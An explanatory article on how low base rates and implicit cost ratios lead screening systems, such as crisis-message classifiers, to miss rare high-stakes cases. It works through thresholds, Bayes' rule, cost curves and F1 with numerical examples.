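# How low base rates lead AI systems to neglect rare, high-stakes cases

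## Base rates, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Screening systems pick out the few cases that need attention. An online clinic might use one to decide which patient messages a crisis worker should read at once. Most messages concern appointments or prescriptions, but a few come from people in danger. The share of all cases that belong to a given category is its *base rate*, which statisticians also call the prevalence or the prior. Emergencies among clinic messages are a *rare class*, an uncommon category where missing a case does serious harm. The rarer emergencies are, the less likely it is that a faintly worrying sentence signals a real one, so the software has less reason to raise an alarm. If emergencies are rare enough, the same reasoning leads it to raise no alarms at all.

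Very low base rates are common in practice. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, found that 0.55% of the 102,471 messages that patients of a US telehealth company sent in October 2022 were potential crises. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, counting only explicit signs. A base rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a case and which messages or users were counted.

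### A message screen in numbers

Suppose that one message in 1,000 is an emergency and that the software gives every message a score. Scores for ordinary messages follow a bell curve with mean 0, and scores for emergencies follow one with mean 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. An average emergency then scores higher than about 98% of ordinary messages, so the software is fairly good at telling them apart. But the curves overlap, so some emergencies score lower than some ordinary messages.

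Real crisis and non-crisis messages overlap in the same way. The telehealth system missed some crisis messages whose phrases, such as "tired of being alive", were not on its keyword list. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a message that did not count as a crisis, although its sender wrote "I used to want things, now I don't want anything". OpenAI describes signals of risk that are subtle, spread over several messages, or "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations".

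The service flags every message that scores above a chosen *threshold*, and it can make two kinds of error. A *miss* (false negative) is an emergency that it does not flag, and a *false alarm* (false positive) is an ordinary message that it does flag. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are emergencies. Half of the emergencies score above 2, so the service flags 50 and misses 50. Only about 2.3% of ordinary messages score above 2, but there are 99,900 of them, so the service raises 2,273 false alarms.

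Three rates summarise these counts. *Sensitivity* is the share of emergencies that the system flags, here 50%; machine-learning papers often call it recall. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary messages that it flags, here 2.3%. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that are emergencies, here 50 out of 2,323, or 2.2%. A crisis worker at this clinic reads about 46 flagged messages for each emergency found.

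Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The counts below are again per 100,000 messages. The last column gives accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Misses | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 2 | 50% | 49,950 | 0.2% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 16 | 15.9% | 15,850 | 0.5% | 84.1% |
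| 2 | 50% | 50 | 2.3% | 2,273 | 2.2% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 84 | 0.13% | 135 | 10.5% | 99.8% |
| Never flags | 0% | 100 | 0% | 0 | none | 99.9% |

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one class, so they don't change when emergencies become more or less common, as long as the messages within each class stay similar. Precision is calculated from both classes, so it depends heavily on how common emergencies are. If one message in ten were an emergency, the same software with a threshold of 2 would have a precision of 71% instead of 2.2%.

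At low base rates, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the imaginary screen had perfect sensitivity but the same 2.3% false-alarm rate, its precision would rise only to about 4%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate limits the performance of software that watches computer systems for break-ins. OpenAI compares its own problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false alarms to achieve useful recall.

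The same effect makes rare classes hard to count. With the threshold at 2, the screen flags 2.3% of all messages when only 0.1% are emergencies, so anyone who took the flagged share for the base rate would get an estimate 23 times the true rate. Published base rates for rare events therefore deserve some caution, and OpenAI includes such a warning with its figures.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The worker who opens a flagged message wants to know how likely it is to be an emergency. Bayes' rule answers this, and it is easiest to use with odds. A base rate of one in 1,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 999: one emergency for every 999 ordinary messages. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is for an emergency than for an ordinary message. The rule then reads:

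posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the stream before anyone looks at the message, and the posterior odds take the evidence into account. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, illustrates the rule with a population that has one sick patient for every four healthy ones. A test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, so three in seven patients who test positive (43%) are sick.

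In the message screen the likelihood ratio of a score follows from the two bell curves. At a score x, the height of a curve with mean m and standard deviation 1 is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2). Dividing the emergency curve (m = 2) by the ordinary one (m = 0) leaves

likelihood ratio at score x = exp(2x − 2)

A score of 1, halfway between the means, has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it isn't evidence either way. A score of 3 has a ratio of about 55, which is strong evidence, but multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 55 gives only about 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%. Even a score of 4, with a ratio of about 403, raises the probability to only 29%.

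A worker who sees the flag but not the score has different evidence and needs a different ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. With the threshold at 2, this is 50% over 2.3%, or about 22. The ratio for a score of exactly 2 is only 7.4; the flag's ratio is higher because the flag also covers much higher scores. Multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by 22 gives 22 to 999, which is again a precision of 2.2%.

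The rule also accounts for the precision of the real telehealth system. A keyword filter first discards most messages, and about one in 18 of those that pass is a crisis, so the prior odds at that stage are 1 to 17. A statistical classifier then flags 97% of the remaining crises and 3% of the remaining ordinary messages, a likelihood ratio of about 32. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 32 to 17, or a precision of 65%, close to the 66% that Swaminathan and colleagues measured. On the unfiltered stream, where the odds were about 1 to 183, a classifier with the same two rates would have had a precision of around 15%.

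The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. The base rate affects only the prior odds, and the content of the message affects only the likelihood ratio. If emergencies become ten times rarer, a message needs close to ten times the likelihood ratio to reach the same posterior odds, so the best threshold rises as the base rate falls.

### Why accuracy misleads

A developer who chose among the table's five options by accuracy alone would pick the system that never flags anything. It classifies all 99,900 ordinary messages correctly and misses all 100 emergencies, which makes it 99.9% accurate. The screen with its threshold at 2 finds 50 people in danger but is 97.7% accurate.

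The same thing happens with real tools, at a far higher base rate. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 tools on 2,000 messages from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers had already excluded purely administrative messages, and physicians judged 165 of the 2,000 (8.25%) to be hazards. A tool that never flagged anything would have been 91.75% accurate, more accurate than any of the 13 tools. The closest, at 91.65%, flagged ten messages and caught four of the 165 hazards. A simple word-based classifier caught 160 of them, but its accuracy was 16.5%.

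That classifier's result is not impressive either. It flagged 1,825 of the 2,000 messages, and picking 1,825 messages at random would have caught about 151 hazards. Sensitivity alone is as misleading as accuracy, because a system that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. A useful description of a screen includes at least one number for each kind of error, plus the base rate in the stream it screens.

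Psychologists encountered this problem long before machine learning. *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) used suicide to set out limits that apply to predicting any infrequent event. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test should allow more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. All 13 Medicaid tools fail that standard, and so does the imaginary screen at every threshold in the table. The standard is sensible when the two errors do about equal harm, but in an emergency screen a false alarm takes a few minutes of a worker's time, while a miss can leave someone in danger without help.

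### Two opposite errors

*Base-rate neglect* is the well-known mistake of judging a case by its individual evidence and ignoring how rare the condition is. In the message screen, a worker might reason that a flag is 22 times more probable for an emergency than for an ordinary message, and conclude that a flagged message has a 22 in 23 (96%) chance of being an emergency. The true figure is 2.2%. The worker has in effect assumed that emergencies and ordinary messages are equally common.

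Psychologists have studied base-rate neglect in people since the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1973, and language models make the same mistake. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, gives an example. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's items and machine B makes 40%; 5% of A's items and 3% of B's are defective. A model under training had to find the probability that a defective item came from A. It used only the defect rates and answered 5/8 (62.5%), but the correct answer is 5/7 (about 71%). The error is modest because the two machines make similar amounts. In a follow-up problem, A makes only 1% of the items. The shortcut still gives 62.5%, but the correct answer is 1.66%.

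It is less certain how prone language models are to base-rate neglect, and most of the measurements come from older models. According to *CogBias* (2026), earlier research found GPT-4 about as prone to it as people are. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed near human level on a task of this type, but with more rigid, rule-based reasoning. The research that *CogBias* reviews also found less neglect, in both people and models, when a problem gave counts of cases instead of percentages.

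Base-rate neglect leads to too much alarm, but a system can also raise too little, even when all its probabilities are correct. A clinic manager who knows that only 2.2% of flagged messages are emergencies might decide that a 2.2% chance doesn't merit anyone's attention, and raise the threshold until almost nothing is flagged. The manager has the probabilities right, so any mistake lies in deciding how to act on them. Reading about 46 messages to find one person in danger may be well worth the time. Developers make the same kind of decision whenever they tune software for accuracy, but it is harder to notice because no one states the judgement that a small chance of disaster can go unexamined.

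*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes both errors in computer security. Operators who ignore how few users are hackers act on every signal and waste a lot of effort on false alarms, while those who ignore the signals get no benefit from the detector. The usual advice against base-rate neglect is to remember how rare the condition is, which is sound for the first group but can make the second group's error worse.

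It is not always wrong to let protection fall as emergencies become rarer. If one message in a million were an emergency, a screen with its threshold at 2 would send workers about 45,500 messages for each emergency it found, and the hours spent on them might do far more good for people in more obvious danger. Lower protection becomes justified somewhere between 46 and 45,500 messages per emergency found, but the base rate alone cannot determine where.

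## Why the best threshold rises as cases become rarer

A clinic that knows its base rate can work out how many false alarms its staff will read for each emergency they find. To decide whether the reading is worthwhile, it also has to compare the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm. Decision theory has a short formula that combines this comparison with the base rate. A screen that sets its threshold by this formula catches a shrinking share of emergencies as they become rarer, and treating each miss as more harmful only delays the decline.

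### The cost rule

Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, each measured against the right decision on the same message. How to set these costs is a hard question in itself, but suppose the clinic has settled it. A message arrives that has a probability p of being an emergency. If the service flags it, there is a 1 − p chance of a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If the service lets it pass, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging costs no more than letting it pass when

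(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_miss

and solving for p gives the rule:

flag when p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The *cost ratio* is the harm of one miss divided by the harm of one false alarm. The threshold is 1/(1 + r), where r is the cost ratio. When both errors are equally bad, the service should flag a message only if it has at least a 50% chance of being an emergency. When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 9%, and when it is 1,000 times as bad, to about 0.1%.

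*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived the rule for machine learning and pointed out that the best action can be one that suits the less probable class. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces the idea in medicine to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which treating a patient is exactly as good as not treating them.

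The best threshold can fall considerably as missed cases become more harmful. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) applied the rule to software that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, in signals from wearable sensors. In a deliberately simple cost model, the best threshold was 38.1% for patients who would have a 2.5% yearly risk of stroke after a missed diagnosis. It fell to 29.3% at a stroke risk of 3.7%, and to 21.8% at 5.5%. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios of about 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6, which rise in proportion to the stroke risk.

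The rule can also be used to infer from a threshold how much worse one error is assumed to be than the other. One American guideline that Dominitz and Manski discuss recommends considering preventive drugs for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. Under the rule, that threshold makes sense if failing to treat a woman who will get cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating one who won't. Dominitz and Manski looked for the reasoning behind a nearly identical figure in another guideline and found none.

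A developer who never chooses a cost ratio still ends up with one, usually 1. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, as Elkan noted, and so in effect apply a threshold of 50%. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) likewise observes that ordinary unweighted training minimises the total number of errors, whichever class they fall in. This can have extreme results. Elkan described how C4.5, a popular program for building decision trees, often simplified a tree until it had no branches and assigned every case to the common class.

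Researchers have often reported that learned models "neglect" or "ignore" the rare class. *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* (2025) argues that when a study counts only the final yes-or-no predictions of decision trees, the threshold is at fault, not the trees. This matters in practice because a clinic can change a threshold in a minute. In the message screen from the previous section, where one message in 1,000 is an emergency, a message that scores 4 has a 29% chance of being one. The software has estimated that chance correctly, but a 50% threshold leaves the message unread.

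### How strong the evidence has to be

The cost rule doesn't include the base rate, so at a cost ratio of 1,000 the service should flag any message with at least a 0.1% chance of being an emergency, however rare emergencies are. But when emergencies are rarer, a message with a given score is less likely to be one, so it needs a higher score to reach 0.1%.

Odds make this visible. A probability of at least C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss) is the same thing as odds of at least C_FA to C_miss. By Bayes' rule these odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so dividing by the prior odds leaves

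flag when likelihood ratio ≥ (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

The costs and the base rate appear only on the right side. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic system trained in a specialist hospital and then moved to general practice, where the same diseases are much rarer. A given scan or blood test is equally strong evidence in both places, but doctors in general practice need stronger evidence before they act.

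If a miss is as bad as a false alarm and one message in 1,000 is an emergency, a message needs a likelihood ratio of at least 999 to be flagged. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio of just under 1 is enough, so the service flags everything that looks even slightly more like an emergency than like an ordinary message. If emergencies then become 100 times rarer, the required ratio rises to about 100.

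The required ratio translates directly into a score. A score of x in the message screen has a likelihood ratio of exp(2x − 2), so

best threshold = 1 + ½ × ln(required likelihood ratio)

This is a special case of a formula from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people judge faint or ambiguous signals. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the formula for any two bell curves of equal width. The best threshold is found by dividing the natural logarithm of the required ratio by the distance between the two means, then adding the result to their midpoint. Here the midpoint is 1 and the distance is 2, so each tenfold fall in the base rate raises the best threshold by about 1.15 points, and each tenfold rise in the cost ratio lowers it by the same amount.

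### The message screen as emergencies become rarer

The table applies the formula to the message screen, first treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, then treating a miss as 1,000 times as bad. The software is the same throughout.

| Base rate | Best threshold, equal costs | Sensitivity | Best threshold, cost ratio 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 84% | −2.45 | over 99.9% |
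| 1 in 100 | 3.30 | 10% | −0.16 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 1.00 | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.61 | 0.02% | 2.15 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.76 | under 0.001% | 3.30 | 10% |

When missed emergencies and false alarms count equally, the screen is already close to useless at a base rate of 1%, and it is even less useful at 1 in 1,000. Out of a million messages, 1,000 of them emergencies, it flags about 11. Seven are emergencies and four are false alarms, and the other 993 people in danger get no response. This threshold still produces the fewest errors, about three fewer than never flagging anything.

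A cost ratio of 1,000 brings sensitivity back to 84% at that base rate, but sensitivity falls to 44% when emergencies are 1 in 10,000 and to about 10% when they are 1 in 100,000. A cost ratio of a million would keep it at 84% down to one emergency in a million messages, and then it would fall in the same way. For any fixed cost ratio, there is a base rate at which the rule misses nearly every emergency. To hold sensitivity steady, the cost ratio would have to rise in proportion to the rarity of emergencies, but an emergency doesn't usually become more harmful to the person in it because fewer other people are having one.

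How soon the decline begins depends on how well the software separates the two classes. If the means were four standard deviations apart instead of two, the equal-cost screen would still catch 61% of emergencies at 1 in 1,000, but only 19% at 1 in 100,000. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for the miss rate. It also reports a test on a balanced set of genetic data in which one class was made steadily rarer, from equal numbers down to 1 in 400. Sensitivity to the rare class collapsed for every type of model, sooner for simple ones such as logistic regression than for large collections of decision trees. Some of that collapse probably occurred because a rarer class also leaves a model fewer examples to learn from. The message screen doesn't have that problem, since its probabilities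 are perfect, but it still misses rare cases.

### How little the best possible screen gains

A clinic could judge whether a screen at a given threshold is worth having by comparing it with two policies that need no software, flagging every message and flagging none. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) introduced a graph that shows this comparison for every base rate and cost ratio at once.

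The horizontal axis of the graph merges the base rate and the costs into one number:

(base rate × C_miss) / (base rate × C_miss + (1 − base rate) × C_FA)

The horizontal axis runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses matter. The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong. A screen with a fixed threshold is a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The diagonals are the two trivial systems, which flag either every case or none. A screen is useful only where its line is below both diagonals, which Drummond and Holte call its operating range.

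With its threshold at 2 and one emergency per 1,000 messages, the message screen raises 2,273 false alarms for every 50 emergencies it finds, so it beats never flagging only if a miss is worse than about 45 false alarms. If a miss is worse than about 1,950 false alarms, the clinic would do better to read every message. Between those two values, the screen is better than either alternative, although another threshold may be better still.

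Researchers sometimes overlook these limits. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated part of a published experiment comparing ways of training decision trees on sonar data at four cost ratios. With both training methods they tried, the two highest ratios, 5:1 and 10:1, fell outside the trees' operating range, so a trivial system would have done better than any of the trees at those ratios.

A better algorithm would widen the operating range, but only up to a point. Drummond and Holte's *Severe Class Imbalance* calculates the best possible classifier's cost reduction, which is the share of the lower-cost trivial system's cost that the classifier removes. If the trivial system is wrong 1% of the time and the classifier 0.4%, the cost reduction is 0.6. The paper uses two bell curves, as in the message screen, but sets them far enough apart that the classifier is wrong only 10% of the time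 when the classes are balanced, which gives a cost reduction of 0.8. This falls to 0.5 at an imbalance of about 10:1 and to 0.25 at about 50:1. Two weaker classifiers, which start at 0.5 and 0.2, are almost indistinguishable from the trivial system at about 20:1.

The imbalance here already includes the costs, so a base rate of 1 in 10,000 with a cost ratio of 1,000 counts as 10:1. The message screen separates the classes less well than Drummond and Holte's best classifier. Its cost reduction is 0.68 at 1:1, 0.28 at 10:1 and about 0.05 at 100:1.

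These figures come from the best rule for the given scores, so further training on the same inputs can't improve them, but new inputs can. A language model that reads a whole message, or a patient's earlier messages as well, has more information than a keyword filter, so emergencies and ordinary messages may overlap less. A small relative saving can also be worth having. In ten million messages with 100 emergencies, the best screen at a cost ratio of 1,000 removes only 5% of the expected harm, but that is the net benefit of finding about ten people while raising some 4,800 false alarms. Drummond and Holte accept that a slight gain occasionally decides whether a system succeeds, though they think such applications are uncommon.

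#### Fat tails

The shape of the two curves matters as much as their distance. With bell curves, the likelihood ratio keeps growing as the score rises, so some score is always high enough to justify an alarm. Drummond and Holte also tried curves with fatter tails, in which extreme scores are more common. With the fattest-tailed of these, the double exponential, the best classifier did no better than the trivial system once the imbalance reached about 8:1. This happens because the likelihood ratio of a double exponential stops growing beyond the peak at the higher score. Once the required ratio exceeds that maximum, no score can justify an alarm, and the best rule is never to flag a case.

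The opposite happens with thin tails. If each class spreads evenly over a limited range and the two ranges only partly overlap, the cost reduction is the same at severe imbalance as at perfect balance. Some emergencies then get scores that no ordinary message gets, so the screen can flag them at any base rate. Drummond and Holte conclude that a classifier stays useful under severe imbalance only if a large fraction of each class lies where the other class doesn't appear. In their informal look at ten standard datasets, only one, about chess endgames, came close to meeting this condition.

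At the clinic, rarity therefore affects some emergencies more than others. A patient who describes a suicide plan in plain words will probably get help even if such messages are extremely rare, because almost no one asking about a prescription writes such a thing. As emergencies become rarer, the screen starts to miss the patients whose messages resemble ordinary ones.

#### When costs and rarity cancel

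The axis of a cost curve multiplies the base rate by the cost of a miss, so a high cost can offset a low base rate. If ordinary cases outnumber rare ones by 100 to 1, a cost ratio of about 100 offsets the imbalance. In the table, when the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the cost ratio is 1,000, the best threshold is 1, the same as for equal costs and equal numbers.

One of the two researchers had worked on detecting failing train wheels, where a rare failure can cause a major accident. Drummond and Holte warn that such high costs inevitably bring a high rate of false alarms. At the balanced point, the message screen raises 15,850 false alarms to find 84 emergencies. Drummond and Holte write that users may find such a rate unacceptable at first, but that evidence of an overall saving should persuade them. They also suggest making the rare class less rare by predicting for larger units, such as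 a whole carriage instead of a single wheel.

### The argument that the neglect is correct

None of this shows that a screen which ignores most rare emergencies is making a mistake. On the contrary, the cost rule supplies an argument that it is right to ignore them:

1. The cost ratio reflects the full harm of both kinds of error.
2. Costs add up linearly, so that the thousandth false alarm costs as much as the first.
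3. The estimated probabilities are accurate, for rare cases as well as common ones.
4. The clinic knows the base rate, and the base rate stays the same.
5. Errors come to light, so that someone can correct the costs, the probabilities or the base rate if they are wrong.
6. Therefore a screen that follows the cost rule does the least expected harm, even if it flags almost nothing.

The first four premises are enough to prove the conclusion at a given moment, and the fifth gives the clinic reason to keep believing the other four. If all five hold, lowering the threshold would do more harm than good. Staff would have to take the extra hours of reading from other work, perhaps from the care of patients they already know to be in danger. The cost ratio already includes the value of those hours and the harm of a missed case, so the severity of a miss is not a further reason to lower the threshold.

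"Correct" here means having the lowest expected loss. As Maniscalco and colleagues stress, a threshold is optimal only for a stated goal. A critic who accepts this goal but disputes the conclusion has to say which premise is false, and any of the premises can be false.

The cost ratio used to set the threshold may be wrong. Suppose emergencies are 1 in 10,000 and a clinic uses a cost ratio of 1,000 when the true one is 10,000. Its screen will catch 44% of emergencies, but with the true ratio it would catch 84%. The right ratio may also vary from person to person. Dominitz and Manski find it curious that the breast cancer guidelines apply one threshold to all women, although age and other illnesses could change how much harm a wrong decision does.

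Costs may not add up linearly either. A clinic with idle staff can review its first few false alarms at almost no cost, which favours a lower threshold, but many false alarms may crowd out other work, which favours a higher one. Non-linear costs therefore don't always favour more protection. Drummond and Holte exclude strongly non-linear costs from their analysis.

Probabilities are hard to estimate accurately enough when the threshold is near 0.1%. A message with a true probability of 0.2% goes unread if the software puts it at 0.05%, and a clinic would need thousands of similar messages to notice the difference. The problem also arises at much higher probabilities. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. Patients in one group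 have a 40% chance of disease and should be flagged, but an overconfident model puts their chance at 22.9%, so they aren't flagged and lose the whole benefit of the lower threshold.

Practitioners can partly correct for this by choosing the threshold from data. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, Sheng and Ling searched for the threshold that would have minimized total errors on past cases, with each error weighted by its seriousness. It outperformed the theoretical threshold on nine of 12 datasets. But the search is reliable only with enough past cases of the rare class, and their datasets had dozens or hundreds of these.

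A wrong base rate does the same damage as a wrong cost ratio. If a clinic sets its screening threshold for one emergency in 10,000 messages and the true rate rises to one in 1,000, the screen still misses 56 of every 100 emergencies. The best threshold for the new rate would miss 16.

The last premise can fail because misses are harder to notice than false alarms. A worker who opens a false alarm recognises it within minutes. A miss stays among the unflagged messages, and staff may never learn of it unless the patient is harmed and someone traces the harm back to the message. The clinic therefore has plenty of evidence that its threshold is too low and hardly any that it is too high.

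## Deciding what a missed case costs

The message screen caught 84% of emergencies when a miss was assumed to be 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 0.7% when the two were assumed to be equally harmful. The software and the base rate were the same in both cases. The argument that a screen may rightly ignore rare emergencies is only as sound as the value assigned to the harm of a miss, and often nobody chose that value.

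### The cost matrix

A *cost matrix* lists the loss from each decision for each kind of case. Suppose reading a flagged message costs the clinic one unit, and an emergency does 1,000 units of harm if nobody reads the message. Help doesn't always work, so suppose an emergency still does 400 units of harm on average when a worker reads the message. Adding the one unit for reading brings that loss to 401.

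| Decision | Ordinary message | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Let it pass | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flag it | 1 | 401 |

The cost of an error is the difference between the two entries in a column. A false alarm costs 1. A miss costs only the harm that a flag would have prevented, which is 1,000 − 401 = 599, so the cost ratio is 599. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that adding the same amount to both entries in a column never changes the best decision, so only these two differences matter.

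Elkan calls a matrix reasonable if the wrong decision costs more than the right one in both columns. If flagging an ordinary message did no harm, the best policy would be to flag everything. If a flagged emergency turned out no better than an unflagged one, the best policy would be to flag nothing, however probable an emergency was. A clinic has this second problem from Friday evening if no one opens its inbox for flagged messages at weekends, and lowering the flagging threshold won't help.

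Elkan also warns against measuring the entries in a cost matrix from different baselines. Researchers use the German credit data to test loan-screening software. In its matrix, refusing a good customer costs 1 (the lost profit), accepting a bad one costs 5 (the lost loan), and correct decisions cost 0. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not they would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Elkan compares two banks with four customers each. The first has one customer for each entry in the matrix and loses 4 overall, while the second lends to four customers who all repay and gains 4. The real difference is 8, but the faulty matrix gives 6. The error wouldn't change any single loan decision, because the difference between accepting and refusing is still 5 for a bad customer and 1 for a good one. It would distort the bank's comparisons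 between years or branches with different mixes of customers.

### Costs that differ from case to case

Using one matrix for all messages means treating every emergency as equally bad. In Elkan's example of card payments, the result of approving a payment depends on its amount. The bank earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses all of it if the payment is fraudulent. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 34%, and a $10,000 payment if the chance is at least about 2%. So it should approve a $20 payment with a 25% chance of fraud but refuse a $10,000 payment with a 5% chance, even though the smaller payment is five times as likely to be fraudulent.

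A clinic that ranks messages by probability alone makes the same kind of mistake. A 1% chance that a patient is about to attempt suicide can deserve attention before a 5% chance that a patient needs a same-day appointment for a rash.

The clinic doesn't know in advance how harmful a particular miss would be, so it has to estimate the harm as well as the probability. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, point out that costs and probabilities are often related, and that the cases with known costs aren't typical of the rest. A clinic learns how much harm a miss did only if the miss is discovered, and the most harmful misses are probably the most likely to be discovered. If so, an average over known misses would overstate the harm of a typical one. Zadrozny and Elkan correct for this with a method that the economist James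 Heckman developed for unrepresentative samples.

### Cost ratios that nobody chose

Many researchers still judge a screen by its accuracy, which sets the cost ratio to 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at the two conferences that don't specialise in health. They note that using accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

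Margineantu (2000), in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, argues that imbalance matters in practice mainly because rare cases are usually very expensive to get wrong. Developers who want a measure better suited to rare classes often switch to the *F1 score*, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

where hits are flagged emergencies. F1 ignores the huge number of ordinary messages that the screen correctly lets pass, so never flagging scores zero. But choosing the threshold with the best F1 also sets a cost ratio, and sets it by accident. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when the probabilities are accurate, this threshold is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. The implied cost of a miss therefore depends on how good the software is.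 The table shows this for one emergency per 1,000 messages.

| Software | Threshold with the best F1 | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every message the same score | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| The message screen | 6.5% | 14 |
| The same, with the means four standard deviations apart | 36% | 1.8 |
| Perfect | 50% | 1 |

An engineer who improved the screen and then tuned it for F1 again would be treating a missed emergency as about an eighth as harmful as before, even though nothing about the patients had changed. At the other extreme, software that can't distinguish the messages at all gets its best F1 by flagging every one. Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem when they assigned 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. If the software no longer had the words that identify a rare label, tuning for the average F1 across labels made it apply that label frequently.

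The threshold also depends on the other cases in the batch, so whether a patient's message is flagged would depend on who else wrote in that day. In one of the paper's examples, an item with a 10% probability is flagged if it is the most probable in its batch, but not if it is among many items with a 50% probability, because the threshold is then about a third.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, compared the costs of misses and flags for a telephone company trying to keep its customers. Each miss lost 24 months of a customer's payments, and each flag cost a $50 offer. The cheapest threshold was between 4% and 7%, roughly five to ten times lower than the one with the best F1, and it saved about $78,000 per 1,000 customers. About a quarter of the customers in the data left, so the cases here weren't rare. The cost model also assumes that every offer succeeds. If only some did,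 each miss would cost less and the best threshold would be higher.

Another convention is to weight each class by its rarity. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, a miss counts as much as 999 false alarms. Ling and Sheng mention this as an option when it isn't known how harmful each kind of error is, but an emergency isn't more harmful just because it is rare.

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends replacing F1 and similar metrics with expected cost, using a cost matrix chosen for the task. To fill in the matrix, a clinic has to decide how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If its staff can agree only on a range, such as 200 to 2,000 times, they can average the expected cost over that range, an approach Flores and colleagues develop. The Brier score, an older measure, averages equally over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, so thresholds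 below 1%, where most emergency screens belong, get only a hundredth of the weight.

### Solving the rule backwards

The breast cancer guideline's threshold of 1.66% implied a cost ratio of about 59. In general, someone who acts at a probability of p or more, and not below it, behaves as if

cost ratio = (1 − p) / p

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who can't say how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm may still be able to name the risk at which they would act.

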